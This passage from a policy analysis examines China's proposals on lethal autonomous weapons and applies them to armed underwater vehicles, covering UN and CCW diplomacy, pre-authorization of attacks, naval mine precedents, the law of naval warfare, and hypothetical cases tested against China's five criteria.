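The list does not require a person to choose or approve a target, so a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself can qualify as acceptable if a supervisor is able to halt it. The Lieber Institute likewise finds China's approach closer to "on the loop" supervision than to human approval of every targeting decision. In one respect, though, the test is stricter than a requirement for approval. A person can approve a target and then lose contact with the weapon, as happens when a submarine cuts the wire to its torpedo, and paragraph 13 makes no exception for the time after that.

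China leaves the enforcement of these conditions to each government, with no provision for inspection, reporting or penalties. Under paragraph 14, countries should choose their own measures and mechanisms "based on their own national situation", and China supports sharing experience through case studies and workshops. Paragraph 15 adds self-restraint in research and development, training for the people who build and use the weapons, and "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life cycle. China does not say how much interaction is necessary. It suggests that states might write ethical norms first, given how fast the technology changes.

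This brings China's second category close to Russia's demand that each state choose its own forms and methods of control. Unlike Russia, China has stated a common standard, which other governments can quote back to it.

### Criticism of the narrow ban

In the Lieber Institute's analysis, Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, considers China's position comfortable and almost free of risk. He argues that the five criteria leave out a wide range of autonomous capabilities, many of which China is developing. Using such weapons could still violate the law of war if they fail to distinguish civilians from combatants or assess proportionality incorrectly in a crowded area. He also worries that it becomes harder to determine who is responsible for an unlawful attack when a weapon is largely autonomous but a person has some part in its use.

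Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges China to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. Mako's remaining complaint is that Beijing reveals very little about these reviews, though he notes that other major powers are also secretive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a Chinese weapon that falls outside the ban has passed any other test.

The 2022 paper contains China's answer to the charge of narrowness. China argues that because civilian industry uses much of the same technology, a broader discussion would produce more disagreement and make any outcome less likely. It adds that a wider prohibition would deprive states of weapons they may legitimately need for defence.

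The argument that a narrow ban is easier to agree on has some force in a forum that works by consensus. China's preferred model is the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, adopted in 1995, which bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently but not the many military lasers that measure distances or guide bombs. States could accept it because they had to give up so little. Supporters of a narrow ban on autonomous weapons can reasonably argue that a limited treaty is better than a broader one if only the limited one includes the major powers.

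The comparison with blinding lasers has a weakness. The protocol made its parties give up a practical weapon that an army might have wanted. China's ban would change very little, and so be easy to agree on, because armies would have little use for a device that kills regardless of target, cannot be stopped and develops beyond its designers' expectations.

A binding version of paragraph 13 would require every state to keep the ability to suspend every autonomous weapon at any time, which would rule out many designs that no one would call indiscriminate. Critics who judge China only by its five characteristics of unacceptable weapons overlook its demanding standard for acceptable ones. But its defenders still have to explain why only the undemanding half of the proposal should become a treaty.

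In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) found that China's understanding of how people and machines should interact "encompasses many shades of grey", despite its repeated support for a legal ban. That fits the gap between paragraphs 12 and 13, where a weapon can be controllable enough to escape prohibition but not enough to count as acceptable.

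### Changes since 2016

China's early position was in some ways stricter. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), written for the convention's Fifth Review Conference, China doubted that lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) could distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, and said they were "incapable of proportionate decisions". It also warned that they would make wars cheaper and more frequent, and that it would be hard to hold anyone to account for their use.

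In its 2016 paper, China supported a binding protocol on the use of such weapons, again on the model of the blinding-laser protocol. One reason it gave was that national weapons reviews could not deal with the concerns, because they "vary from state to state" and have no binding legal force. The same objection applies to its 2022 proposal, which asked states to regulate acceptable weapons by measures of their own choosing.

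The judgment about proportionality is also hard to reconcile with the later paper. If a machine cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage, an acceptable weapon can comply with proportionality only when a person weighs them. China has not said when that person must do so or what information they must have.

In 2016 China also dismissed "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague concepts that could not replace a strict definition of the human role. Mako says China has consistently demanded "meaningful human control", but the 2022 paper speaks only of "human control". Campaigners use the full phrase to mean a person's informed decision about an attack, while a supervisor with a switch can satisfy China's wording.

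The five characteristics appeared in April 2018. According to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the Chinese delegation announced on 13 April that it wanted to negotiate a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners following the session noted that the delegation stressed the ban would cover only use. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a competition to test fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were consistent, since a ban on use alone would still allow development and testing, but they did not suggest much restraint.

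China's written submission was more guarded than its delegate's remarks. Lawfare, which published the same analysis, observed that the position paper, released a few days earlier, omitted the support for a binding protocol that China had expressed in 2016. The paper instead emphasised existing legal norms and described autonomous weapons very narrowly.

*China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post about Qiao-Franco and Bode's article, reproduces the 2018 list, which is worded nearly the same as the 2022 one. In 2018 the five characteristics defined LAWS, so a weapon without one of them was not a LAWS and no new rule would have applied to it. In 2022 they defined only the unacceptable kind. The proposed ban stayed the same, but a weapon without one of the characteristics was now still an autonomous weapon that states ought to regulate.

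Between those papers, in December 2021, China submitted a broader position paper on military artificial intelligence to the Sixth Review Conference. The 2022 paper refers to it as the source of China's proposals on AI security. Later Chinese statements often take the same broad approach, mentioning LAWS as one item in a longer passage on AI and the law of war.

China again supported a treaty, but with a condition. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024), the delegation called it necessary to reach a legally binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", and hoped that states would soon agree on definition, characterisation and scope. A year later, in the ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), the delegation told the same committee that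 it supported negotiations "when the conditions are mature". It added that states should seek consensus on the characterisation of the weapons and the scope of regulation before negotiating.

The two statements also differ on control. In 2024 the delegation said that weapon systems "should remain under human control". In 2025 it asked that the use of AI be "safe, reliable and controllable" and called for restraint in developing AI weapons. "Controllable" is looser, because a weapon can be controllable while nobody is controlling it. But both were short speeches on conventional arms in general, and one change of wording is weak evidence of a change in policy.

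The same caution applies to China's *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November, which mentions neither the five characteristics nor a binding instrument on LAWS. These omissions do not show that China had dropped its criteria. Most of the paper is about landmine clearance, aid and the health of the convention, and on autonomous weapons China only welcomes the GGE's work and hopes for "substantive progress as soon as possible". China submitted the paper after a meeting that the organisers had cut from three days to one and devoted to administrative decisions, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Mako, writing in March 2026, found the cumulative threshold unchanged in China's contributions to the GGE through 2025 and saw no new Chinese working papers or shifts in rhetoric in early 2026.

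### Votes in the General Assembly

Votes in the United Nations General Assembly show which governments want negotiations to begin, though they cannot bind states on this subject. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted resolution L.41 on 6 November 2025. According to the Lieber Institute, 156 states voted in favour. The United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained.

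The resolution was fairly mild. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the international campaign for a treaty, it stressed the urgency of the problem and called on the convention's parties to complete the GGE's set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiation".

China's stated positions do not obviously lead to an abstention. It says that the convention is the most appropriate forum and that it supports a binding instrument. Resolution L.41 directed the work to that forum and pointed towards a binding instrument without fixing a date. The most likely explanation is that L.41 treated negotiation as the next step after the elements, while China wanted to agree on definition and scope first and leave the timing open. Abstaining also kept China apart from both the large majority and the two powers that voted no. This explanation is inferred from China's statements, and the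 delegation may have had other reasons.

The majority grew slightly the following year, when 163 states backed a First Committee resolution in October 2026, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. The ICRC described the text as a call to negotiate an instrument, which is firmer than the 2025 language. Its statement does not break down the remaining votes, so it is not clear from this source whether China abstained again.

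### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Before it began, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. The protocol would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). China has proposed the same two-part structure since 2022. The disagreement is about which weapons to prohibit and whether international law should regulate the rest.

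At a preparatory meeting in September, the Chinese delegate had favoured "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies", according to the United Nations transcript. He hoped the parties would use the GGE's report to reach "a commonly acceptable plan of work" for the next stage.

Other states at the same meeting were much more specific. Sri Lanka asked for an explicit mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, and Panama wanted a sixth protocol to the convention. New Zealand said it was time to move from deliberation to negotiating binding rules. France hoped for a mandate "to discuss a future instrument". The United States wanted one that would build on the GGE's work, and Russia was ready to continue discussing "separate questions". China's position was closer to France's than to Panama's or Russia's, because it wanted rules but did not say whether they should be binding.

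The outcome was a two-year mandate that left the legal force of the new rules open, which suited that position. The GGE is also to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She said the path to one was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

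China could have blocked the mandate and did not. Its recorded statements do not establish that it was ready for a protocol, although Farge did not name it among the opponents of binding rules. In October 2025 it supported a binding instrument under conditions, and in September 2026 it supported new rules and a plan of work without mentioning a protocol. China could hold both positions and still conclude in 2028 that the conditions have not matured.

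Since 2024 China has asked for agreement on the characterisation of LAWS and the scope of regulation. It will now be somewhat harder for China to use the lack of agreement as an excuse, because the GGE's report of September 2026 contains a description of the weapons that all parties, including China, accepted. The description does not require a weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to evolve. China's five characteristics therefore no longer determine which weapons the negotiations cover, though China can still propose them as the test for what to ban. The parties have not agreed on the scope of regulation, and any of them can prevent agreement by withholding consent.

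### The responsible-AI summits and the Shenzhen talks

China has also taken part in summits on responsible military AI outside the convention. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, and its declarations are not binding. In The Hague in February 2023, China joined some 60 countries in a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, it declined to endorse a more detailed "blueprint for action" that about as many countries accepted. In Geneva, too, China has been readier to support a principle than a text that applies it.

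Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while the Review Conference was still in session. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "superintelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved.

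The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's proposal in that passage covers AI as a whole, while Bessent describes an agreement about military decisions. The accounts are compatible, but only the American one contains a commitment about the use of force. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

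Bessent's account is also unclear about what the agreement covers. "Any military decisions" would include a decision to fire one torpedo, but "major military actions" might not. Nobody has defined "major", and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. He also said that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

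The two governments are unlikely to turn the understanding into law soon. Trump said at a regional summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. Even if applied literally, the understanding would demand less than China's 2022 paper. Bessent spoke of a person being involved when an operation is launched, and someone who orders an armed vehicle to sea is involved in that sense even if no one can suspend the vehicle a week later.

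## Giving permission to attack before launch

A person can decide about an attack at several points, including when ordering an armed vehicle to sea. Engagement authority is the permission to use a weapon against a target, or the person or rule that holds that permission. A commander might keep the permission until the vehicle reports a target, or give it to an officer on shore. Pre-authorization means writing the permission and its conditions into the vehicle's orders before launch, so that the vehicle can fire without further human approval.

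### Where a person can hold the decision

An attack by a UUV goes through six stages.

1. Mission order. A commander sets the area, the dates and the kinds of target, and staff turn these into settings in the vehicle's software.
2. Launch of the vehicle. Until a crew puts it in the water, anyone in charge can cancel the mission by leaving it on its cradle.
3. Entry into the area. The vehicle reaches the waters where it may use its weapons, perhaps days after launch. Its orders could require a fresh signal from shore before it arms itself.
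4. Detection. The sonar picks up a noise and the software works out what made it.
5. Weapon release. A torpedo leaves its tube.
6. Weapon run. The torpedo searches for the target and homes in on it. A person could still steer it through a wire, but only with a working link to the vehicle at the other end.

Common definitions of autonomous weapons depend on the moment of activation. The Pentagon's directive, which Sari (2026) quotes, covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". For a UUV, activation could mean launch or arming at the edge of the patrol area a week later. Two navies with identical vehicles could therefore give different dates for the last human decision.

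Authority is also seldom held by one person. The directive reproduced by Scharre (2023) places the same duty of care on people who authorize or direct the use of such weapons and on those who operate them. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, criticised the Geneva talks for treating human control over the final "trigger pull" as the solution to the risks of autonomy. The criticism applies well to a UUV. An officer who approves a torpedo launch based on a blurred sonar trace may prevent fewer mistakes than a planner who kept the whole patrol away from a ferry route. But the planner works with the oldest information and knows nothing about the vessel that the torpedo will hit.

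### A submarine passes: a worked example

How much permission a navy must give before launch depends on whether there will be time to request it before an attack. The following example uses invented but plausible figures and does not describe any Chinese vehicle.

A UUV waits at 100 metres with a sonar that can hear a quiet submarine 5 kilometres away. A submarine passes at 5 metres a second (about 10 knots), coming no closer than 3 kilometres. Its path through the sonar's range is 8 kilometres long, so the contact lasts 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The vehicle needs four minutes to classify the noise, and climbs at about half a metre a second. It then sends a sound recording and a track, totalling 2 megabits, over a satellite link at 10 kilobits a second. The people ashore take ten minutes to decide.

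| Time after detection | Vehicle that asks | Vehicle with pre-authorization |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Hears a noise | Hears a noise |
| 4:00 | Classifies it as a submarine and starts to climb | Classifies it as a submarine and fires |
| 7:00 | Raises its mast | Its torpedo, at 20 metres a second, reaches the submarine |
| 9:00 | Has a working satellite link | |
| 12:20 | Finishes sending the evidence | |
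| 22:20 | The commander approves the attack | |
| 22:30 | Receives and checks the order | |
| 25:30 | Is back at 100 metres and must find the submarine again | |
| 26:40 | The submarine leaves sonar range | |

The vehicle that requests permission to attack has 70 seconds left. If it finds the submarine immediately, its torpedo needs another five minutes to catch up, because the submarine is now moving away.

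Small changes in the assumptions can change the outcome. If the submarine passes at 4 kilometres instead of 3, the contact lasts 20 minutes and the order arrives too late. If an officer with the evidence on a screen decides in two minutes, the vehicle is back at depth with nine minutes to spare. The human decision is the slowest step, and it takes longer the higher the request has to go. A loud merchant ship leaves ample time to ask, because a sonar that detects it 20 kilometres away could follow it for more than an hour if the ship is moving at 10 metres a second. The argument that there is no time for a human decision is therefore strong for quiet submarines but weak for most surface ships.

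The delay also makes the evidence older. By the time the commander approves the attack, the submarine has moved 5.5 kilometres since the vehicle classified it. It is still the same submarine, but the commander knows less about which other vessels are nearby.

Asking for permission to attack has drawbacks even when there is time for it. A transmission gives away the vehicle's position and may also reveal that it has found something. The vehicle also has to ask about false alarms, so three doubtful contacts a day would mean 63 trips to the surface in a three-week patrol. Sending the same evidence by sound at 100 bits a second would take more than five hours. The vehicle could send a short label instead, such as "submarine, 90 percent", but the person ashore would then be approving the software's conclusion without being able to check it.

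### Mines and torpedoes as precedents

Navies have authorized attacks in advance for well over a century. The older weapons differ in what a person decides and how long before the explosion they decide it.

| Weapon | What a person decides | When | What the weapon does alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moored contact mine | Place, depth and number | At laying, often months before | Explodes against any hull that touches it |
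| Homing torpedo | Which contact to attack | Minutes before the hit | Steers towards the noise or echo it picks up |
| CAPTOR | Where to lay it, against submerged submarines | At laying, weeks or months before | Detects a submarine and releases a torpedo |
| Chinese EM-52 rising mine | Place and settings | At laying, up to a year before | Detects a vessel and fires a rocket at it |

A person who lays a moored mine does not choose which ship it will hit. Later mines that lie on the seabed and sense a ship's magnetism or sound can be given more detailed instructions. *Chinese Mine Warfare* (Erickson, Goldstein and Murray 2009), a study for the US Naval War College, describes two Chinese types, the 500 and the 1000, that can let up to 15 ships pass before exploding. They can destroy themselves after as many as 500 days. They can also wait up to 250 days before arming, so the crew that lays one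 could be setting up an attack that happens months later.

With a homing torpedo, a person chooses the target but does not fully control what the torpedo hits. In 1943, when Germany introduced torpedoes that homed on propeller noise, its submarine captains had orders to dive deep after firing in case the torpedo turned back on them. Still, the captain has studied the contact just before firing, and a torpedo that covers 10 kilometres at 20 metres a second runs for a little over eight minutes.

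CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", combines a mine and a torpedo. VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR mine*, a page by American patrol-aircraft veterans, describes a moored mine with a passive sonar and enough computing power to tell a submarine's sound from a ship's. When an enemy submarine comes close, the mine releases a Mark 46 torpedo, which attacks only submerged targets. CAPTOR was the US Navy's standard anti-submarine mine during the Cold War, so a weapon could already detect and classify a target and release a torpedo without a human decision decades ago. The public description does not explain how the mine would recognise a submarine as hostile. Commanders presumably had to keep their own submarines away from it.

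China has weapons of this kind. *Propelled Warhead*, a US Navy training slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, groups the Chinese rising mine with CAPTOR. It describes the type as listening passively, then switching to active sonar to locate the target and attack. According to Erickson and colleagues, China began developing rocket mines in 1981 and produced its first in 1989. Their table lists the EM-52 as 3.7 metres long with a 140-kilogram charge. One fuse keeps watch, an acoustic fuse starts the attack and a pressure fuse sets off the charge. The mine's sellers claim that it rises from 200 metres in five seconds and hits 80 percent of ships within its range. Military Periscope's *EM-52 rocket-propelled rising mine* gives an operating depth of 110 metres, but notes that some sources claim 200. The mine's processor is programmable, so whoever sets it can influence what the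 mine attacks.

China has also imported the PMK-2, a Russian mine that releases a torpedo. Erickson and colleagues cite a researcher at China's 705 Institute who wanted a mine like CAPTOR for very deep water. They report that China can switch some of its mines on and off with coded sound signals, including the Te 2-1, which has settings for safe, combat and detonate. A person can keep the authority to attack until arming such a mine, long after the crew has laid it. The study is 17 years old, so it is better evidence of what China has long been able to do than of what its navy has today.

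### What changes when the weapon searches

Permission to attack covers much more sea for a three-week UUV patrol than for a mine, though the length of time is not new, since a Chinese mine can wait more than eight months to arm. A mine that detects targets one kilometre away covers about 3 square kilometres. A UUV with a sonar range of 5 kilometres, travelling at 5 kilometres an hour for three weeks without crossing its own track, would sweep about 25,000 square kilometres, roughly 70 percent of the area of Taiwan. Whoever approves that patrol is approving attacks on vessels anywhere in that area, and most of those vessels have not yet set out.

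The vehicle also has more options than a contact mine, which has only one possible response. The software of a UUV with four torpedoes must select which contacts to follow, which to ignore and when to save a torpedo for a better target. The commander sets rules for these choices but cannot foresee the situations in which the software will apply them. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, is concerned in work with the Red Cross that autonomy puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences. Mines already increased the distance in time, and torpedoes increased it in space. A UUV that searches for targets increases both, and its software makes the result harder to predict.

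The line between older weapons and armed UUVs is not sharp. Marine Technology News (2025) describes the US Navy's mobile mine as essentially a heavy torpedo that travels to a programmed point, sinks to the seabed and waits. The Navy calls its planned successor, MEDUSA, a medium-class UUV. China's EM-56 is also a mobile mine, with a range of 13 kilometres in the American study's table. Neither mobile mine searches for anything on the way.

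China's AJX002 seems closer to these mobile mines than to a vehicle that hunts for targets. According to Naval News, it probably lays deep-water mines that release a torpedo or rocket. If so, its commander decides at the same time where the vehicle will leave its mines and what they may attack. A crew laying mines from a ship can see that traffic is heavier than expected and turn back. The AJX002 has no crew to make that check, and a commander ashore would learn very little from its few sensors.

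### The Hague convention and the naval manuals

The *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) remains the only treaty on naval mines. Its preamble concedes that "the existing position of affairs makes it impossible to forbid" them and sets out to restrict them instead. Chatham House explains that emerging naval powers wanted to keep mines for blockades and for slowing pursuers.

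Its rules deal mainly with what happens after control ends. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, an unanchored mine within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and a torpedo when it misses its target. The treaty also forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast and ports with the sole purpose of intercepting commercial shipping, but a commander can avoid this ban simply by naming a second purpose.

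The Netherlands keeps the official list of parties to the *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*. Its treaty database, Verdragenbank, shows that China acceded on 10 May 1917 without reservation and that the treaty entered into force for China on 9 July. The accession predates the People's Republic by 32 years, but a change of government does not normally end a state's treaties, and the list shows no renunciation, so China is a party on paper.

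It is unclear how much the treaty binds Beijing. Article 7 limits it to wars in which every belligerent is a party, and the Philippines is not on the Dutch list of parties. On a strict reading, the treaty would stop binding any belligerent if the Philippines entered a war over Taiwan. China might also deny that a war over Taiwan was international. A Chinese handbook on the law of military operations, according to Erickson and colleagues, says that the treaty restricts mines but that its signatories seriously undermined it by violating it extensively in the Second World War. Erickson and colleagues read the handbook as concluding that national interests prevail over legal norms.

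China's Piao-1 drifting mine, which entered service in 1974, can operate for two years, but the treaty's limit is one hour. Using it would break the treaty unless some mechanism disarms it soon after release. The original model also could not tell friendly vessels from enemy ones. Some Chinese sources claim that the navy has stopped developing drifting mines because they are hard to control, although a 2007 Chinese textbook still discussed them at length.

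The treaty's text does not cover newer mines such as CAPTOR and the EM-52, which sense a ship from a distance. It covers only "automatic" contact mines, and War on the Rocks explains that "automatic" means outside the miner's direct control. The law article *Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* concludes that the treaty has nonetheless influenced customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Plotnikov objects that some writers simply presume the treaty is customary.

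The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* fills part of the gap, although the ICRC stresses that it is not binding. Paragraphs 79 to 84 extend the Hague rules to mines of every kind. Torpedoes must sink or become harmless at the end of their run, and states must record where they lay mines. States must also announce armed minefields, unless the mines can detonate only against military objectives. A navy that trusts its mines to distinguish warships from other ships therefore has no duty under this rule to announce its minefields.

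The manual's general rule on precautions applies to "those who plan, decide upon or execute an attack", so a planner who pre-authorizes a UUV has legal duties even if nobody is watching when it fires. Under the rule, planners are judged by the information available to them, which may help one who could not have known that a cruise ship would appear three weeks later. They must also take all feasible measures to find out what else is in the area of attack, which is hard to do weeks ahead for an area that no one has yet fixed. The ICRC (2026) holds that the law requires human assessments specific to the context, which favours a later decision.

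The newer manual deals directly with uncrewed vessels. Defense One (2023) explains that the San Remo text did not foresee them, and that experts from Australia, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the Newport Manual to fill the gap. None of the experts was Chinese. Fink's *The Newport Manual* (2025) describes the manual as an attempt to state the law as it is. Like the San Remo text, it does not bind states.

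The second edition of the Newport Manual treats the remotely controlled explosive boats of Russia and Ukraine as weapons because their users expend them, according to co-author James Kraska's summary, *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2025). The manual also holds that an autonomous vessel may still be under the command of an officer on another ship or ashore. On that view, an officer in Qingdao could remain in command of a UUV that had been out of contact for a week, and be responsible for what it does, even though the officer could not send it any messages.

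States have not agreed whether an armed UUV is a warship, a torpedo or a naval mine, according to Nasu and Letts in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*. If the rules for torpedoes applied, the vehicle would have to become harmless at the end of its run. If it counted as a free-floating mine, it would have to become harmless within an hour of its operator losing control, which would rule out almost every patrol described here. If it counted as a warship, these limits would apply only to the weapons it fires.

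### Who should hold the authority, in Chinese writing

Few public Chinese texts discuss who may approve a torpedo launch by a machine. The clearest statement comes from outside the armed forces, in the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (July 2019). The paper described human soldiers as "the ultimate decision makers" on when to enter and leave the chain of operations. It said the biggest challenge in joining humans and machines was ensuring that people can take over at any time.

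The same paper also argues for delegation. It predicts that once hypersonic weapons and swarms arrive, there will be "flash wars" in which autonomous fighting between intelligent systems "might be the only way out". This argument draws on a January 2018 article by Chen Hanghui in the military newspaper *China National Defense News* and on a European essay. Chinese officers call war shaped by AI "intelligentized" warfare, and the government's July 2019 defence white paper described it as on the horizon. The association does not reconcile the two positions. It lists as an open question whether a commander should activate a machine merely because it reacts faster than a person, and asks for a definition that separates the autonomy of mines from that of drones and missiles.

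The flash-war argument applies poorly to the sea floor. It depends on speed and uses examples such as cyberattacks, where a human reaction is always too slow. In the worked example, a person has the minutes needed to decide, and the obstacle is the trip to the surface. Chinese engineers who want vehicles to decide for themselves need an argument based on silence instead. Ma and colleagues at the Navy Submarine Academy came close to making one in 2023, since they did not justify machine decisions by speed alone. But they were studying how a vehicle could decide to fire, rather than which officer may give it permission to do so.

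China's command system discourages giving an uncrewed vehicle permission to attack before launch. The 1982 constitution makes the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which directs the armed forces, responsible for the commission's work, and in most units an officer and a political commissar share command. Control is tightest over nuclear weapons. Erickson and colleagues, who found Chinese articles on the theoretical merits of nuclear sea mines, warned in 2009 that such mines could undermine China's historically centralized control. For about a decade the military press has also complained of officers who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions, and leaders who share those doubts may be slow to trust a machine.

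Chinese commanders may also trust a UUV more than a junior officer. When out of contact, a submarine captain uses his own judgment, while a UUV applies conditions that headquarters wrote. A headquarters that distrusts its captains could therefore see pre-authorization as a way to keep the decision for itself. This is an inference from how the system works, and no public Chinese regulation confirms it. Real-time approval fits centralized command badly. If a request had to pass through a fleet headquarters and a theatre command, the answer would probably take longer than the ten minutes allowed in the example, and the target submarine would be gone.

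## China's criteria applied to undersea weapons

China's proposal may let a navy authorize an attack before launch, depending on the weapon's design and the meaning of a few phrases in the 2022 working paper. Five hypothetical cases show where the wording matters. None describes a vehicle that China is known to have. In each case, the navy keeps its own submarines out of the area.

1. A vehicle patrols at 100 metres. When it finds a submarine, it surfaces, sends the evidence ashore and fires only if an officer approves.
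2. A vehicle has orders to attack any submarine in a set area for 30 days. Every six hours it rises to about 15 metres, where VLF radio can reach it, and listens for an order to abort.
3. The vehicle has the same orders as in case 2 but no receiver. After 30 days it disarms itself and goes home.
4. A vehicle lays a mine and leaves. The mine releases a torpedo when it hears a submarine, and it cannot receive signals.
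5. The vehicle is the one in case 3, but its recognition software keeps learning at sea.

| | 1: asks first | 2: listens for an abort | 3: no receiver | 4: the mine | 5: keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes, torpedoes | Yes, torpedoes | Yes, torpedoes | Yes, one torpedo | Yes, torpedoes |
| Autonomy | No, an officer approves each attack | Doubtful, because someone can call it off every six hours | Yes, unless programming counts as control | Yes, unless programming counts as control | Yes, unless programming counts as control |
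| Impossibility of termination | No, the officer can refuse | No, though an order may arrive hours late | Yes, unless the 30-day limit counts | Yes | Yes, unless the 30-day limit counts |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, submarines only | No, submarines only | No, submarines only | No, submarines only | Not at launch |
| Evolution | No | No | No | No | Probably |
| Has all five, so banned | No | No | No | No | No |
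| Meets the test for acceptable systems | Probably | Depends on "at any time" | No | No, if the test applies to mines | No |

The proposed ban would cover none of the five cases. Case 5 comes closest, with four of the characteristics. It lacks the fifth, attacking regardless of target, only because its orders name a kind of target. A vehicle whose recognition software mistook one fishing boat in twenty for a submarine would be dangerous and probably unlawful, but it would still lack this characteristic.

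### Whether programming counts as human control

The most disputed cells are in the autonomy row. China defines autonomy as "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". In case 3, somebody chose the area, the dates and the kind of target before launch. If that choice counts as part of executing the task, a human intervened and the vehicle is not autonomous by China's definition.

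If programming counts, the vehicle in case 3 has two characteristics instead of three, and the vehicle in case 5 has three instead of four. More seriously, the ban then covers no weapons, for the same reason as if the launch order counted.

If the process excludes programming and begins when the vehicle starts to carry out its orders, cases 3, 4 and 5 have the autonomy characteristic, so the ban could apply to something. Case 2 remains doubtful. Nobody has to act during its 30 days, but an officer can act at each of 120 listening times, and it is odd to call control absent when it is available.

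China's wording suggests that programming a weapon does not count as human control. In paragraph 15, China calls for human-machine interaction "throughout the life cycle" of a weapon, which includes its design and preparation. Paragraph 11 refers more narrowly to the process of executing a task, and could have used the broader phrase if it was meant to include preparation. Counting programming as control would also make the paper's proposed ban meaningless, which is another reason to doubt that reading.

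However, China counts decision as a link in the killing chain, and a planner who orders attacks on "any submarine" has arguably already made part of that decision. The chain would then contain a human contribution even if the vehicle completes it alone. Türkiye has taken a similar position on a different text, the GGE's report. As the group was finishing the report on 4 September 2026, the Turkish delegate stated for the record that human control need not be constant or direct. According to the machine-made United Nations transcript, she added that the report did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorized beforehand.

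At the same session the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, recorded how the group understood its description of lethal autonomous weapons. The group distinguished between attack planners choosing a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, and setting a class within which the system decides what to attack. Setting a class does not exclude a weapon from the description. "Any submarine in this area for 30 days" is plainly a class, while an order to follow and sink one submarine that a patrol aircraft has just found would be closer to a specific target. The chair was interpreting the GGE's text, not China's paper, but China joined the consensus on that text. This makes it harder for Beijing to argue that naming a class of target is enough human intervention by itself.

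A government should apply whichever reading it prefers throughout. Weapons in the acceptable category must be "always under human control". A government that counts programming as control to avoid the ban can also say that case 3 meets this requirement. But it still has to show that people can suspend the vehicle at any time, and programming doesn't help with that.

### Vehicles that fit neither category

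Like the radar-hunting drone with no radio link, the vehicle in Case 3 is neither unacceptable nor acceptable under China's criteria. It avoids the unacceptable category because it discriminates and does not evolve, but it fails the test for acceptable weapons because for 30 days nobody can suspend it. This holds under both readings of "the entire process".

Counting the possibilities suggests that this is the main question the scheme leaves open. The characteristics other than lethality can be combined in 16 ways. Eight include indiscriminate killing, which existing law already forbids. In four of the other eight, somebody can stop the weapon, so it may qualify as acceptable. In the remaining four, the weapon discriminates and nobody can stop it. Two of these are hard to picture, because somebody would have to intervene in the weapon's task without being able to end it. The other two are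 cases 3 and 5, an autonomous weapon that does not learn and one that does.

The scheme therefore does not settle whether an armed vehicle sent out of contact is acceptable, unless the weapon is already illegal. On land or in the air, a designer can usually move such a weapon into the acceptable category by adding a radio, but under water a vehicle normally has no communications link.

Counting each characteristic as either present or absent is too simple for indiscriminate killing. A vehicle that recognises submarines badly would lack this characteristic but still fail the requirement of distinction in paragraph 13, so it would fit neither category even if it had an excellent receiver.

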